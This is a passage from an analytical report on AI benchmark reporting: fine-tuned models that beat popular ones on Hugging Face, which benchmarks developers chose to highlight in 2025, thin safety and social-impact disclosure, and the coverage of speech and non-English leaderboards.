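Scores were also concentrated on a few benchmarks, as they had been on Papers with Code. MMLU-Pro had 142 scores and GPQA had 115, together 23% of the total, while the other 42 boards averaged about 20 each. Three of the boards that VIDRAFT led had only 11 or 12 scores, so first place there shows that a model beat the few others whose scores someone had chosen to submit.

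### Model pages with no results

Most models on Hugging Face are not on the official boards. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) puts the number of models on the site at over two million. Even if each of the 1,108 rows belonged to a different model, the official boards would cover about one model in 1,800.

A model's page may contain results that are not on any leaderboard, but it often has little information. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) examined 500 models for sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). About 80% of them lacked detailed information about the model, its training and its evaluation. The study also tested the models, using nearly 80,000 human annotations, and concluded that about 88% of the authors had overstated their model's performance. Some of these overstatements may be honest, because models often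 do worse on texts that differ from those their developers used.

Downloads are even more concentrated. According to Kahana and colleagues, 0.0015% of models account for 95% of all downloads, which is about 30 models if that applies to the whole site. Among models derived from Qwen2.5-3B, the two official versions get more than 80% of downloads. People may stick to the popular models because they are the best, or because they have no way of knowing which of the others are good.

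### Testing 2,000 models for hidden gems

To find out which explanation is right, Kahana and colleagues tested models that few people had scored. They chose four popular base models and, for each, selected the 300 most downloaded fine-tuned versions and 100 others at random. They did the same for adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a base model) where enough existed. Many of the selected models failed to download or run, which left 2,026.

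Every model answered the same 2,500 questions, split evenly among science, general knowledge, sentence completion, Python programming and grade-school mathematics. Kahana and colleagues call a model a hidden gem if it is outside the most-downloaded 1% of its group, scores in the group's top 1%, and outscores every model in the most-downloaded 1%. They found a hidden gem in each of the four groups, both on the full set of questions and on each subject.

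| Base model | Models tested | Random pick, all questions | Best popular model, all questions | Best gem, all questions | Best popular model, mathematics | Best gem, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 479 | 58.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 650 | 59.9% | 78.3% | 79.1% | 89.7% | 92.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 280 | 43.1% | 55.6% | 69.6% | 40.6% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 617 | 60.1% | 71.3% | 74.7% | 83.2% | 96.0% |

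The popular models were much better than a random pick, but they were not the best available. Among the Llama models, for example, about 40 scored higher overall than the best popular one. A table that covers only well-known models therefore exaggerates how good a typical model is, and can also leave out the best.

Some of the smaller gains could be luck. Kahana and colleagues picked the best of several hundred models and reported its score on the same questions they had used to pick it, so that score is probably somewhat too high. On 2,500 questions, a score near 79% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is as large as the overall gain in the Qwen2.5-7B group. The gains of 14 points for Mistral and 12.8 points in mathematics for Llama are too large to be luck.

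The test conditions may also have affected the ranking. Kahana and colleagues ran each model with and without its system prompt (its standing instructions) and kept the better result for each subject. They also cut off answers in mathematics and programming at 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. A model that writes out long reasoning before its answer could reach that limit first and lose points on problems it was able to solve.

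The Llama model that scored 96% in mathematics was an official Nvidia release, and its page gave a score on the same mathematics test. It counts as hidden only because few people downloaded it. Most of the other gems were much harder to find, because 19 of the 24 winning entries (six for each base model) had no performance results on their pages. Another three had results only for Southeast Asian languages, which did not measure the skill in question. The last was the model in the Qwen2.5-3B group that was best at Python programming, and its page reported a score for Fortran instead.

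Testing all two million models this way would take far too much computation, so Kahana and colleagues also developed a method that needs less. It gives every model in a group the same few questions, keeps the best 100 and tests those on more questions over four further rounds, dropping models after each one. With an average of 50 questions per model instead of 2,500, it found a model whose average rank was between 1.6 and 3.6, depending on the group. The 30 questions per model in the first round are enough to discard most of the weak models but far too few to give them a score worth publishing, so filling in a leaderboard would still require a full test of each model.

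## The benchmarks that developers chose to announce in 2025

Companies usually publish a table of benchmark scores when they announce a new model. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in announcements during 2025. They argue that such announcements, rather than peer-reviewed papers, now define the state of the art for researchers and the public.

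### How the study counted benchmarks

Seven of the developers were Western (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI) and four were Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). They released 139 models that year. The announcements for 112 of these highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they highlighted 231 different ones. According to the dataset's page, *Benchmarking Cultures 25*, a benchmark counted as highlighted only if the announcement gave its name and a score in a main table or figure.

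Baack and colleagues chose prominent developers based on their performance on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, and a Stanford University list of notable models, so the results may not hold for small developers. The study covers a single year and relies on blog posts and press releases rather than model cards, so a benchmark missing from an announcement may still appear in a longer document. The dataset lists the benchmarks in each announcement but not the scores, so readers can't tell from it whether developers preferred the benchmarks on which their models did best.

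To rank the benchmarks by popularity, Baack and colleagues took the geometric mean of two counts:

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases)

If two developers highlight test A in 30 releases and eight developers highlight test B in 12, A scores √(2 × 30), or about 7.7, and B scores √(8 × 12), or about 9.8. B ranks higher because more developers use it, although it appears in fewer than half as many releases. A plain count of releases would have favored the tests preferred by the companies that release the most models.

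### A few shared tests and many that appear once

Most of the benchmarks had a single user. The counts below follow from the percentages that Baack and colleagues published.

| Number of developers or releases | Benchmarks used by that many developers | Benchmarks used in that many releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 (63.2%) | 89 (38.5%) |
| 2 | 30 (13.0%) | 31 (13.4%) |
| 3 | 23 (10.0%) | 29 (12.6%) |
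| 4 | 11 (4.8%) | 17 (7.4%) |
| 5 | 4 (1.7%) | 16 (6.9%) |
| 6 or more | 17 (7.4%) | 49 (21.2%) |

AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, was at the other extreme, appearing in 46.8% of the releases analyzed. The tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Baack and colleagues don't say how many releases they used to calculate these percentages, but the figures fit 44, 23 and 15 out of 94. The total may be lower than 112 because they counted different sizes of a model as one release.

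Reporting can be both concentrated and fragmented because an announcement has room for many benchmarks. A developer can include a few that everybody recognizes and add others that nobody else uses. Readers can then compare models only on the skills that the shared benchmarks measure, because the other benchmarks provide no common score.

Most pairs of models have no common score on even the most popular test. If 44 of 94 releases report AIME 2025, both models report it in (44 × 43) / (94 × 93), or 22%, of possible pairs. For the fifteenth most popular benchmark, the share is 2.4%. Some pairs will share another test, and announcements may also give scores for rival models, which the dataset doesn't record, so the share of pairs with a common score is somewhat higher than these figures.

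The common tests also change quickly. Of the benchmarks highlighted in 2025, 59.7% had come out in 2024 or 2025. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) describes one result of this. Indian models have their strongest scores on MMLU and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, but the developers of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models report scores on neither. Several leading models had already passed 90% on MMLU, so it no longer distinguished between them. Dropping it made sense for their developers, but it left Indian developers without recent scores from leading models to compare with their own best results.

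Developers also label the same test differently. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, yet only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader who compares two companies' "reasoning" scores may therefore be comparing different skills.

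### Mathematics, science and tests written by industry

Baack and colleagues classify ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks as at least partly tests of mathematics. One of the three researchers assigned the categories and the others reviewed them. The count of ten is generous, because it includes GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science test GPQA. By the researchers' own breakdown, its questions are 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. Four of the 15 benchmarks are purely mathematical: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and MATH.

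Tests of general knowledge also lean toward science, to varying degrees. Baack and colleagues say that the five most popular all focus heavily on science, technology and mathematics. That is true of GPQA Diamond and of Humanity's Last Exam, in which 41% of the questions are mathematical and 9% cover the humanities and social sciences. The older MMLU focuses less on these subjects, with 33% science and technology, 23% humanities and 21% social sciences. As developers replace MMLU with the newer tests, they report less about history, law and similar subjects.

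Developers prefer mathematics and coding benchmarks partly because test makers can take problems from existing competitions and a program can check the answers. Over the course of 2025, however, tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge appeared less often in announcements, while tests of agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) appeared more often. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks dated from 2025, so no older model had a score on them at its release.

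The number of coding tests has kept growing since then. *SLR-Eval* (2026) counted 26 public coding benchmarks in 39 releases by six developers between October 2025 and October 2026, this time including model cards and system cards. In 24 of the 26, the task specifies what the software should do, and the model has to achieve it. According to *SLR-Eval*, the public documentation of all 26 describes no task in which the model must judge whether the required behavior is a good idea. The paper introduces its own benchmark for software specifications, which creates an incentive to find this gap, but the gap is plausible. Deciding what a program should do is a large part of a software engineer's job.

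Companies write many of the benchmarks. Of the people who wrote those in Baack and colleagues' dataset, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, industry's share was 49.3%, and among authors in the West it was 64.5%. These figures count authors rather than benchmarks, so a benchmark with a large team has more weight than one written by two people. More directly, developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own.

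A developer that writes a test knows its contents and can build it around what its models do well, but it may also simply need a test that doesn't exist yet. Authors' affiliations don't reveal every connection between a developer and a test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a very difficult math test, and used it to advertise its o3 model at the end of 2024. OpenAI and the test's makers had agreed to keep the partnership secret until that release, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the test.

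Developers can also choose which version of a model to run on each benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". If so, two scores in the same column of an announcement may come from different models.

### Western and Chinese developers, closed and open models

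Baack and colleagues also ranked the benchmarks separately for different groups of developers and models. The table shows ten of the overall top 15.

| Benchmark | Task | Overall | Western | Chinese | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
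| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 4 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 6 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 9 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 10 | 14 | 8 | 35 | 6 |
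| MMMLU | MMLU translated into other languages | 11 | 8 | 45 | 8 | 19 |

AIME 2025 ranks first overall despite ranking third in each group, because every other test ranked below third in at least one group. The groups differ most on image and language tests. MMMU ranked second and the translated MMLU eighth among Western developers, but they ranked 30th and 45th among Chinese developers. Readers will therefore find fewer scores for comparing Chinese and Western models on images or on languages other than English and Chinese.

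The split between closed and open models partly overlaps with the one between Western and Chinese developers, since Chinese developers mostly release open-weight models, and 11 developers are too few to separate the two easily. Part of the difference may also come from the products, because a developer has no use for MMMU if its model accepts only text. Some of it seems to reflect how advanced the models were. MMLU ranked 35th among closed models and sixth among open-weight ones, as one would expect if the developers of the strongest models had dropped a test that was too easy for them.

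### Humanity's Last Exam after the critique

Humanity's Last Exam is a test case for whether developers drop a benchmark after someone finds errors in it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in January 2025. In July, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, reported that published research directly conflicted with the answers to about 29% (± 3.7 points) of the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions. Scale AI, one of the test's creators, later did its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%.

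Developers kept using the test. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of its mentions in 2025 announcements came after the critique, and they conclude that criticism doesn't seem to affect a benchmark's popularity much. The test also kept its standing with academics. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, 2026), which presents the test, appeared in *Nature* six months after the critique.

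The 60% is weaker evidence than it looks. About half of the time between the test's release and the end of 2025 came after the critique, so an even spread of mentions would already have put about 50% there. New tests also tend to gain users in their first year, and developers may have released more models in the second half of the year. The critique could therefore have slowed the test's growth without stopping it. It would be better to compare the share of announcements that used the test before and after July with the same shares for a new test that nobody had criticized. Baack and colleagues recorded the release dates needed for this but don't report the result. Their figure does show that developers did not abandon the test.

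Developers also had some reason to keep it. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the questions. If 29% of these had wrong answers and the rest of the test were sound, about 5% of all answers would be wrong. That would matter little when models score 25%, but much more as scores approach 100%. But FutureHouse's figure doesn't cover the other subjects, so the overall error rate could be higher or lower.

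Researchers had also found many errors in MMLU, including wrong answers in the key, but it was still the tenth most popular benchmark in 2025. Developers of the leading models have since stopped reporting it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment* says they stopped because scores had reached the top, not because answers were wrong. This suggests that developers drop a test when it no longer separates the best models, and that errors alone may not be enough to make them drop it.

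Developers' choices also affect which benchmarks get audited. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) chose part of its sample by taking benchmarks that appeared in at least two of five recent release reports. This rule focuses the audit on influential benchmarks, but it would have excluded any that only one developer used, which was 63% of those highlighted in 2025. The audit partly makes up for this by also including benchmarks from recent conference papers.

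### Few safety scores that readers can compare

According to Baack and colleagues, none of the 231 benchmarks addresses bias, potential harms or safety. For example, they found no test of whether a model resists prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of the model. They note that developers usually put such results in model cards, which fewer people read.

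The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), shows which common benchmarks developers reported for seven leading models. It lists nine tests of general capability and nine of what it calls responsible AI, which includes safety, fairness and truthfulness.

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported, out of 9 | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported, out of 9 |
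|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| All | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

Both counts depend on how the sources classify benchmarks. Stanford HAI includes SimpleQA, the eighth most popular benchmark in the announcements, among its responsible-AI tests because it measures truthfulness. Baack and colleagues classify it as a test of factuality, so it doesn't affect their count of zero.

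A zero in the table also doesn't mean that a developer did no safety testing. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine providers publish numerical safety results and six compare one version of a model with another. Grok 4.1's model card has results on malicious requests in several languages, and Llama 4's covers cyberattacks, weapons and child safety. Readers mostly lack scores on the same tests from different developers. They also can't be sure that a result still applies to the model they are using, because providers have no public way of linking a safety evaluation to the exact version in service.

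A shortage of tests doesn't explain this, since *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 safety benchmarks. Their quality may be part of the explanation. In 66% of them, the makers didn't specify which risks the test was meant to uncover, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed or failed. A developer could reasonably doubt that such a score is good evidence about real harm.

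Developers report less about some kinds of model. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) examined the public documents for 14 image and video generators that appear on popular leaderboards. Among those with a model card or system card, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examined ten open-weight models from the developers with the most downloads. The documents for six mentioned filtering the training data for safety, but few covered whether a user could easily remove a model's safeguards. Models in both groups may have safeguards that their developers have not publicly documented.

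### Social impact, and why developers leave it out

The EvalEval coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, made a much broader count in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The paper covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. The researchers scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. A 0 means no mention, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result and 3 enough detail to interpret the result properly.

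Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The method accounts for part of this gap. Reuel and colleagues found the third-party papers by searching for the seven subjects, so these papers nearly always covered at least one of them, whereas a developer's report scored 0 on each subject it left out. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, not how good its tests were. The paper discloses that some members of the coalition had worked on models in the sample.

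The differences between subjects don't have the same problem, since they come from the same set of reports. Companies gave the most detail on sensitive content, such as hate speech, with an average of 0.97. The average was 0.30 for privacy and 0.13 for the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Only 15 of the 186 developers' reports (8.06%) mentioned such work at all. *ES-Trace* (2026) found that the model cards of 26 models that write code also largely neglected social and labor matters. The cards differed mainly between model families, so the developer's habits seem to matter more than what the model is for.

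Reporting on environmental costs has fallen sharply, from an average of 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. Different developers entered the sample over time, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines between successive models from the same developer. Reporting on bias declined too, though less steadily, averaging 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third.

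Developers had measured energy use and emissions before, so a lack of methods can't fully explain the decline. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that build models. One said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad", so they report nothing. Another said that, in the current political climate, bias was "something we downplay". If companies withhold a figure because it looks bad, that figure is missing not at random. Ten interviews can't show how common this is, and interviewees also gave more innocent reasons, such as a lack of staff and good tests.

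Third parties can fill some of these gaps by, for example, testing a model for bias, but they cannot find out how much a company paid its data labelers or how much electricity a training run used unless the company tells them. They also concentrate on popular models, most of them American or Chinese. A little-known model may have no report on its social impact from its developer or anyone else.

### Good reasons to leave a test out

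Developers have a reasonable case for choosing their own tests. A company that sells a coding assistant tells its customers more with a test of software repairs than with a history exam. A fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, as MMLU's decline shows, and would have left out the planning tests that appeared in 2025. Cost is another reason, especially for small developers.

Some qualities are hard to measure with a single common test. Stanford HAI points out that a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "safety card" that makes benchmark scores optional and puts more weight on the model's origins. For a fine-tuned model, knowing its base model and whether anyone retested it after the changes may be more useful than another benchmark score.

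These arguments are strongest when the developer would have made the same choice without seeing the scores, as when it omits MMMU because its model can't read images. They don't justify running ten coding tests and announcing only the best four. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment* warns against treating a missing score as a sign of poor performance, because developers often omit a test once it has become too easy. It adds that they may also omit tests for strategic reasons. Announcements rarely give the reason for an omission, and the *Benchmarking Cultures 25* dataset has no column for it.

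## Leaderboards for speech and for languages other than English

Public leaderboards cover speech and languages other than English less thoroughly than English text. A speech recognition leaderboard and a survey of multilingual benchmarks give a rough idea of the size of the gap and its likely causes.

### The Open ASR Leaderboard

Hugging Face launched the Open ASR Leaderboard in September 2023 to compare automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, which turn recorded speech into text. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes its methods and results. By 27 March 2026 it listed 86 systems from 26 organizations, tested on 12 datasets. Nine of the datasets are in English and contain about 485 hours of test recordings, while no other language has more than 33 hours.

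The leaderboard ranks systems by their average word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words a system got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100% if a system adds enough words. On the *Open Danish ASR Leaderboard*, which uses five public test sets, OpenAI's small Whisper-base model averages 122%.

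Unlike the Open LLM Leaderboard, this one includes closed systems (12 of the 86). Its scripts send the recordings to seven companies' paid services and score the text that comes back. The published tables give no speeds for these services. Hugging Face timed the open models on one type of Nvidia chip, but it can't control the hardware behind a paid service.

Anyone can add a model by submitting the scripts that test it and the resulting scores. Hugging Face checks the scripts on its own computers before updating the table. By March 2026, 29 such submissions had added 56 models. This process keeps the scores comparable, but which models are covered depends on who submits them. Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI account for 40 of the 86 systems. Nvidia has the most, with 18, and three of the paper's nine authors work there, though the scripts are public and others can rerun them. Most speech models are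 not in the table. Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard*, a blog post from November 2025, counted about 27,000 on the company's site, when the leaderboard compared just over 60.

### What the multilingual and long-recording tracks added

The main ranking uses English clips of up to about 30 seconds. In 2025 Hugging Face added a track for longer English recordings and another for German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. The table shows percentage word error rates for some of the systems in Srivastav and colleagues' condensed results. The full tables online may fill some of the gaps.

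| System | Open | Languages supported | Short English clips | Five other languages | Long English recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | Yes | 14 | 5.42 | 3.83 | 9.73 |
| Zoom Scribe v1 | No | 1 | 5.47 | | |
| Nvidia Canary Qwen 2.5B | Yes | 1 | 5.63 | | 11.2 |
| Alibaba Qwen3 ASR 1.7B | Yes | 52 | 5.76 | 5.11 | |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | No | 90+ | 5.83 | 2.67 | 7.32 |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | No | 99 | 6.21 | 3.23 | 8.34 |
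| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | Yes | 99 | 7.44 | 4.81 | 11.2 |
| Meta Omnilingual LLM 7B v2 | Yes | 1,676 | 8.14 | 4.39 | |

Error rates can be compared within a column but not between columns, because each track uses different recordings. All three non-English datasets contain only recordings of people reading aloud, while the English ones also include meetings, interviews and earnings calls. The low rates for the five other languages therefore don't mean that the systems transcribe them better than English.

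The new tracks changed the order considerably. An open model leads on short English clips, but closed services hold the top two places in the multilingual track and the top four on long recordings. ElevenLabs has the lowest error rate in all five languages.

Eleven systems appear in both the short-English and the multilingual results. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.20, where 1 would mean they were identical and around 0 that they were unrelated. Much of the mismatch comes from Qwen3 ASR, which ranks second of the 11 in English and last in the other languages. Without it, the correlation is 0.52. The correlation between short and long English recordings, also based on 11 systems, is 0.49. These samples are too small for precise estimates and consist mostly of strong systems. The correlations would probably be higher across all 86 systems, since a very weak system tends to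 do badly everywhere. An English ranking is therefore likely to be more useful for ruling out poor systems than for choosing among the leaders.

Supporting more languages can also reduce a model's accuracy in English. Nvidia's Parakeet went from one language to 25 between its second and third versions, and its English error rate rose from 6.05% to 6.32%. A developer who cares mainly about the English ranking has a reason to leave other languages out.

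Coverage of English also had gaps. Hugging Face's leaderboard listed Whisper Large v3's error rate on long recordings as 6.43% in November 2025 and 11.2% in March 2026. Between those dates the leaderboard grew from 11 datasets to 12, and the addition was probably CORAAL, a collection of interviews with speakers of African American English. If nothing else changed, Whisper's error rate on those interviews is about 25%.

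Most of what Hugging Face added to the Open ASR Leaderboard in 2026 was also in English. *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Hugging Face, 2026) introduced 11 private test sets with about 30 hours of American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian English. Keeping them private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but the default ranking doesn't count them. In November, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) announced two more accents. The exception was Hindi, introduced together with more Indian English in *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language* by Bezzam, Banga and colleagues. They found that models with nearly the same overall score on Indian English could score substantially differently depending on the speaker's region.

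Researchers who reuse the leaderboard's data may narrow it further. *Position* (2026), a paper on how much evidence is needed to claim a new state of the art, covers 39 of the models and only English tasks, "for simplicity".

### A survey of 2,024 multilingual benchmark papers

For text, *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys papers on computational linguistics from 2021 to 2024. The researchers screened the abstracts with a language model, checked the results by hand and kept 2,024 papers with labeled datasets. They excluded machine translation, datasets that combine text with other media, and English-only benchmarks.

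English was still the most common language, appearing nearly 1,000 times, presumably because many multilingual benchmarks include it for comparison. Chinese, Spanish, French and German were also near the top, while languages with little digital text appeared much less often. China, India, Germany, the UK and the US produced at least 40% of the benchmarks. News, social media and Wikipedia were the largest sources of text, while health accounted for 4.5% of benchmarks and law for 3.8%.

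Most of the benchmarks (61.4%) were not translations. Human translators produced 13.2%, and machine translation tools, most often Google Translate, produced at least 19%. Wu and colleagues don't report how many were translated from English, but the share can't be more than 38.6% of all benchmarks.

### Translated tests, local tests and users' votes

Wu and colleagues also checked whether benchmarks rank models as people do. They tested 30 language models on eight benchmarks in Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian, and compared each ranking with the one from users' votes on Chatbot Arena.

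| Benchmark | Task | Lowest correlation with votes | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | Grade-school mathematics | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| ARC | School science | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| XNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Global MMLU | Exam questions, translated by people | 0.33 | 0.49 |
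| MMLU | Exam questions, translated by machine | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| XQuAD | Finding answers in a passage | 0.11 | 0.30 |

For Chinese, Wu and colleagues added CMMLU, a test built from Chinese exams. Its correlation with the votes was 0.68, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for the two translated versions of MMLU. They conclude that translation is not enough and that locally written benchmarks are crucial.

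One local test in one language is weak support for that conclusion. With 30 models, the 95% confidence interval around the 0.68 correlation is roughly 0.4 to 0.85, although the comparison between tests is somewhat more precise than that because the same models took all of them. A version of ARC translated by Google Translate reached 0.82 in Chinese, higher than the local exam. Using human instead of machine translation for MMLU raised its correlation by less than 0.03 in every language. The subject of a test seems to matter at least as much as how it was translated. Wu and colleagues give no figures for English, so MMLU might match English speakers' votes just as poorly.

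The results for mathematics and science are the best evidence that an English test can remain useful in another language. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends less on language, so a clumsy translation does less harm. Users' needs are also partly similar across languages. In samples of 10,000 requests in each of six languages, including English, writing tasks made up 30 to 45% of requests in every language. Mathematics made up 3 to 7%, so the test that best matched the votes measured something people seldom asked for. All these languages have hundreds of millions of speakers or a large presence online, and the findings may not extend to languages with much less text to train on.

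A translated test also omits anything its original authors didn't think of. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a benchmark on Indian culture in 12 languages, which the company built with local experts. OpenAI notes that about 80% of people don't speak English as their primary language.

### Why coverage is thin

Good test data takes a lot of work. The Hindi and Indian English sets on the Open ASR Leaderboard contain recordings of 4,888 speakers from hundreds of districts, which native linguists transcribed in several stages. Licenses for three of the leaderboard's original 12 datasets also bar commercial use. The work and the licenses are well documented, but it is an inference that they explain why a particular language has no test. Wu and colleagues estimate that the benchmarks in their survey cost over $11 million, but they assume ten cents for every example, so we can't tell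 from their figure whether benchmarks in less common languages cost more.

Metrics designed for English can fail for other languages. Before scoring, the Open ASR Leaderboard standardizes transcripts with software based on English rules, such as turning "zero" into "0" and British spellings into American ones. Hindi needs different rules. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026), which tests speech recognition in Indian languages, gives the example of a four-word sentence in which the word for "certainly" can be written with or without a dot under its first letter. If the reference transcript has the dot and the system omits it, the standard word error rate is 25%, although Hindi speakers read the two sentences as identical. The paper reports the same problem with English words mixed into Indian languages, because those words have no standard spelling there. The project therefore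 compares each transcript with a set of acceptable spellings, and Hugging Face uses this method for Hindi. Someone has to compile those spellings for every new language, which may delay its inclusion, though no source measures the delay.

Some scores are missing because a model can't take the input, and these gaps are easy to document. Of the 25 systems in Srivastav and colleagues' condensed English results, eight support only one language. The Open LLM Leaderboard excluded tests with images or sound for the same reason.

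Models can be missing from a leaderboard because nobody submitted them. In November 2025 a reader asked why the Open ASR Leaderboard had no models from China. One of the post's authors replied that this was unintentional, that most models came from the community, and that the reader could submit one. By March 2026 the leaderboard had two models from Alibaba and one from Z.ai. Anyone can propose a dataset too, but the speech researcher Wei Chu commented in May 2026 that many good open datasets get overlooked because their creators have no sales teams. Chu gave no count to support this opinion.

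The role of funding is mostly inferred. According to Wu and colleagues, academics release about 70% of multilingual benchmarks, often using public sources that may not reflect how people use the technology. Commercial data suppliers provided the private English sets. Such companies plausibly collect data in the languages their customers pay for, but nobody has traced a missing benchmark to a lack of funding. Wu and colleagues also describe a vicious circle in which models do badly in a language, researchers turn to languages where progress is easier to show, and the gap widens. This resembles the loop that Koch and colleagues proposed for popular datasets, and neither has been tested.

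### Choosing a speech model for Swahili

In 2026 the Kenyan company MsingiAI let farmers try a voice agent over ordinary phone calls, in Swahili with some English mixed in. 林 (2026) reports in *肯亞語音AI試接農民電話，混語與口音考驗辨識* that the company noted problems with background noise and occasional made-up content. Suppose another team wants to build a similar service and starts with the Open ASR Leaderboard's English ranking from March 2026.

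The first model on the list, Cohere's, supports 14 languages. If Swahili isn't one of them, the team moves on to Zoom's, which supports only English, as do two others in the top ten. Meta's Omnilingual model, which supports 1,676 languages, is in 53rd place, so the team may never get to it. But Omnilingual made fewer errors than Qwen3 ASR in French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, even though Qwen3 tied for fifth place in English. (In German, Qwen3 was better.)

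Those results are a reason to test Omnilingual, but they are not Swahili scores, and the multilingual track had no African languages at the time. The ranking is also poorly suited to models built for a single language other than English. Lemn Lab's *BuzzASR* is a set of 102 such models, including ones for Zulu and Yoruba, each made by fine-tuning Whisper Large v3. The developers report that these models beat the original in 89 of the languages.

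Commercial comparisons have similar gaps. Speko's *The Router for Voice AI* lists 23 speech recognition models, 11 of them measured only in English, and finds four different winners across nine languages. Speko sells a service that picks a model for each language, so it benefits if readers believe that the best model varies by language.

In a March 2026 preprint, Hillary Mutisya and John Mugane reached an error rate of just 3.24% for Swahili on 1,000 clips from speakers whose voices were not in the training data. The clips come from Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. Farmers on the phone pause, correct themselves and switch languages within a sentence, sometimes within a word, and their accents can change how place names sound. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many errors the service would make.

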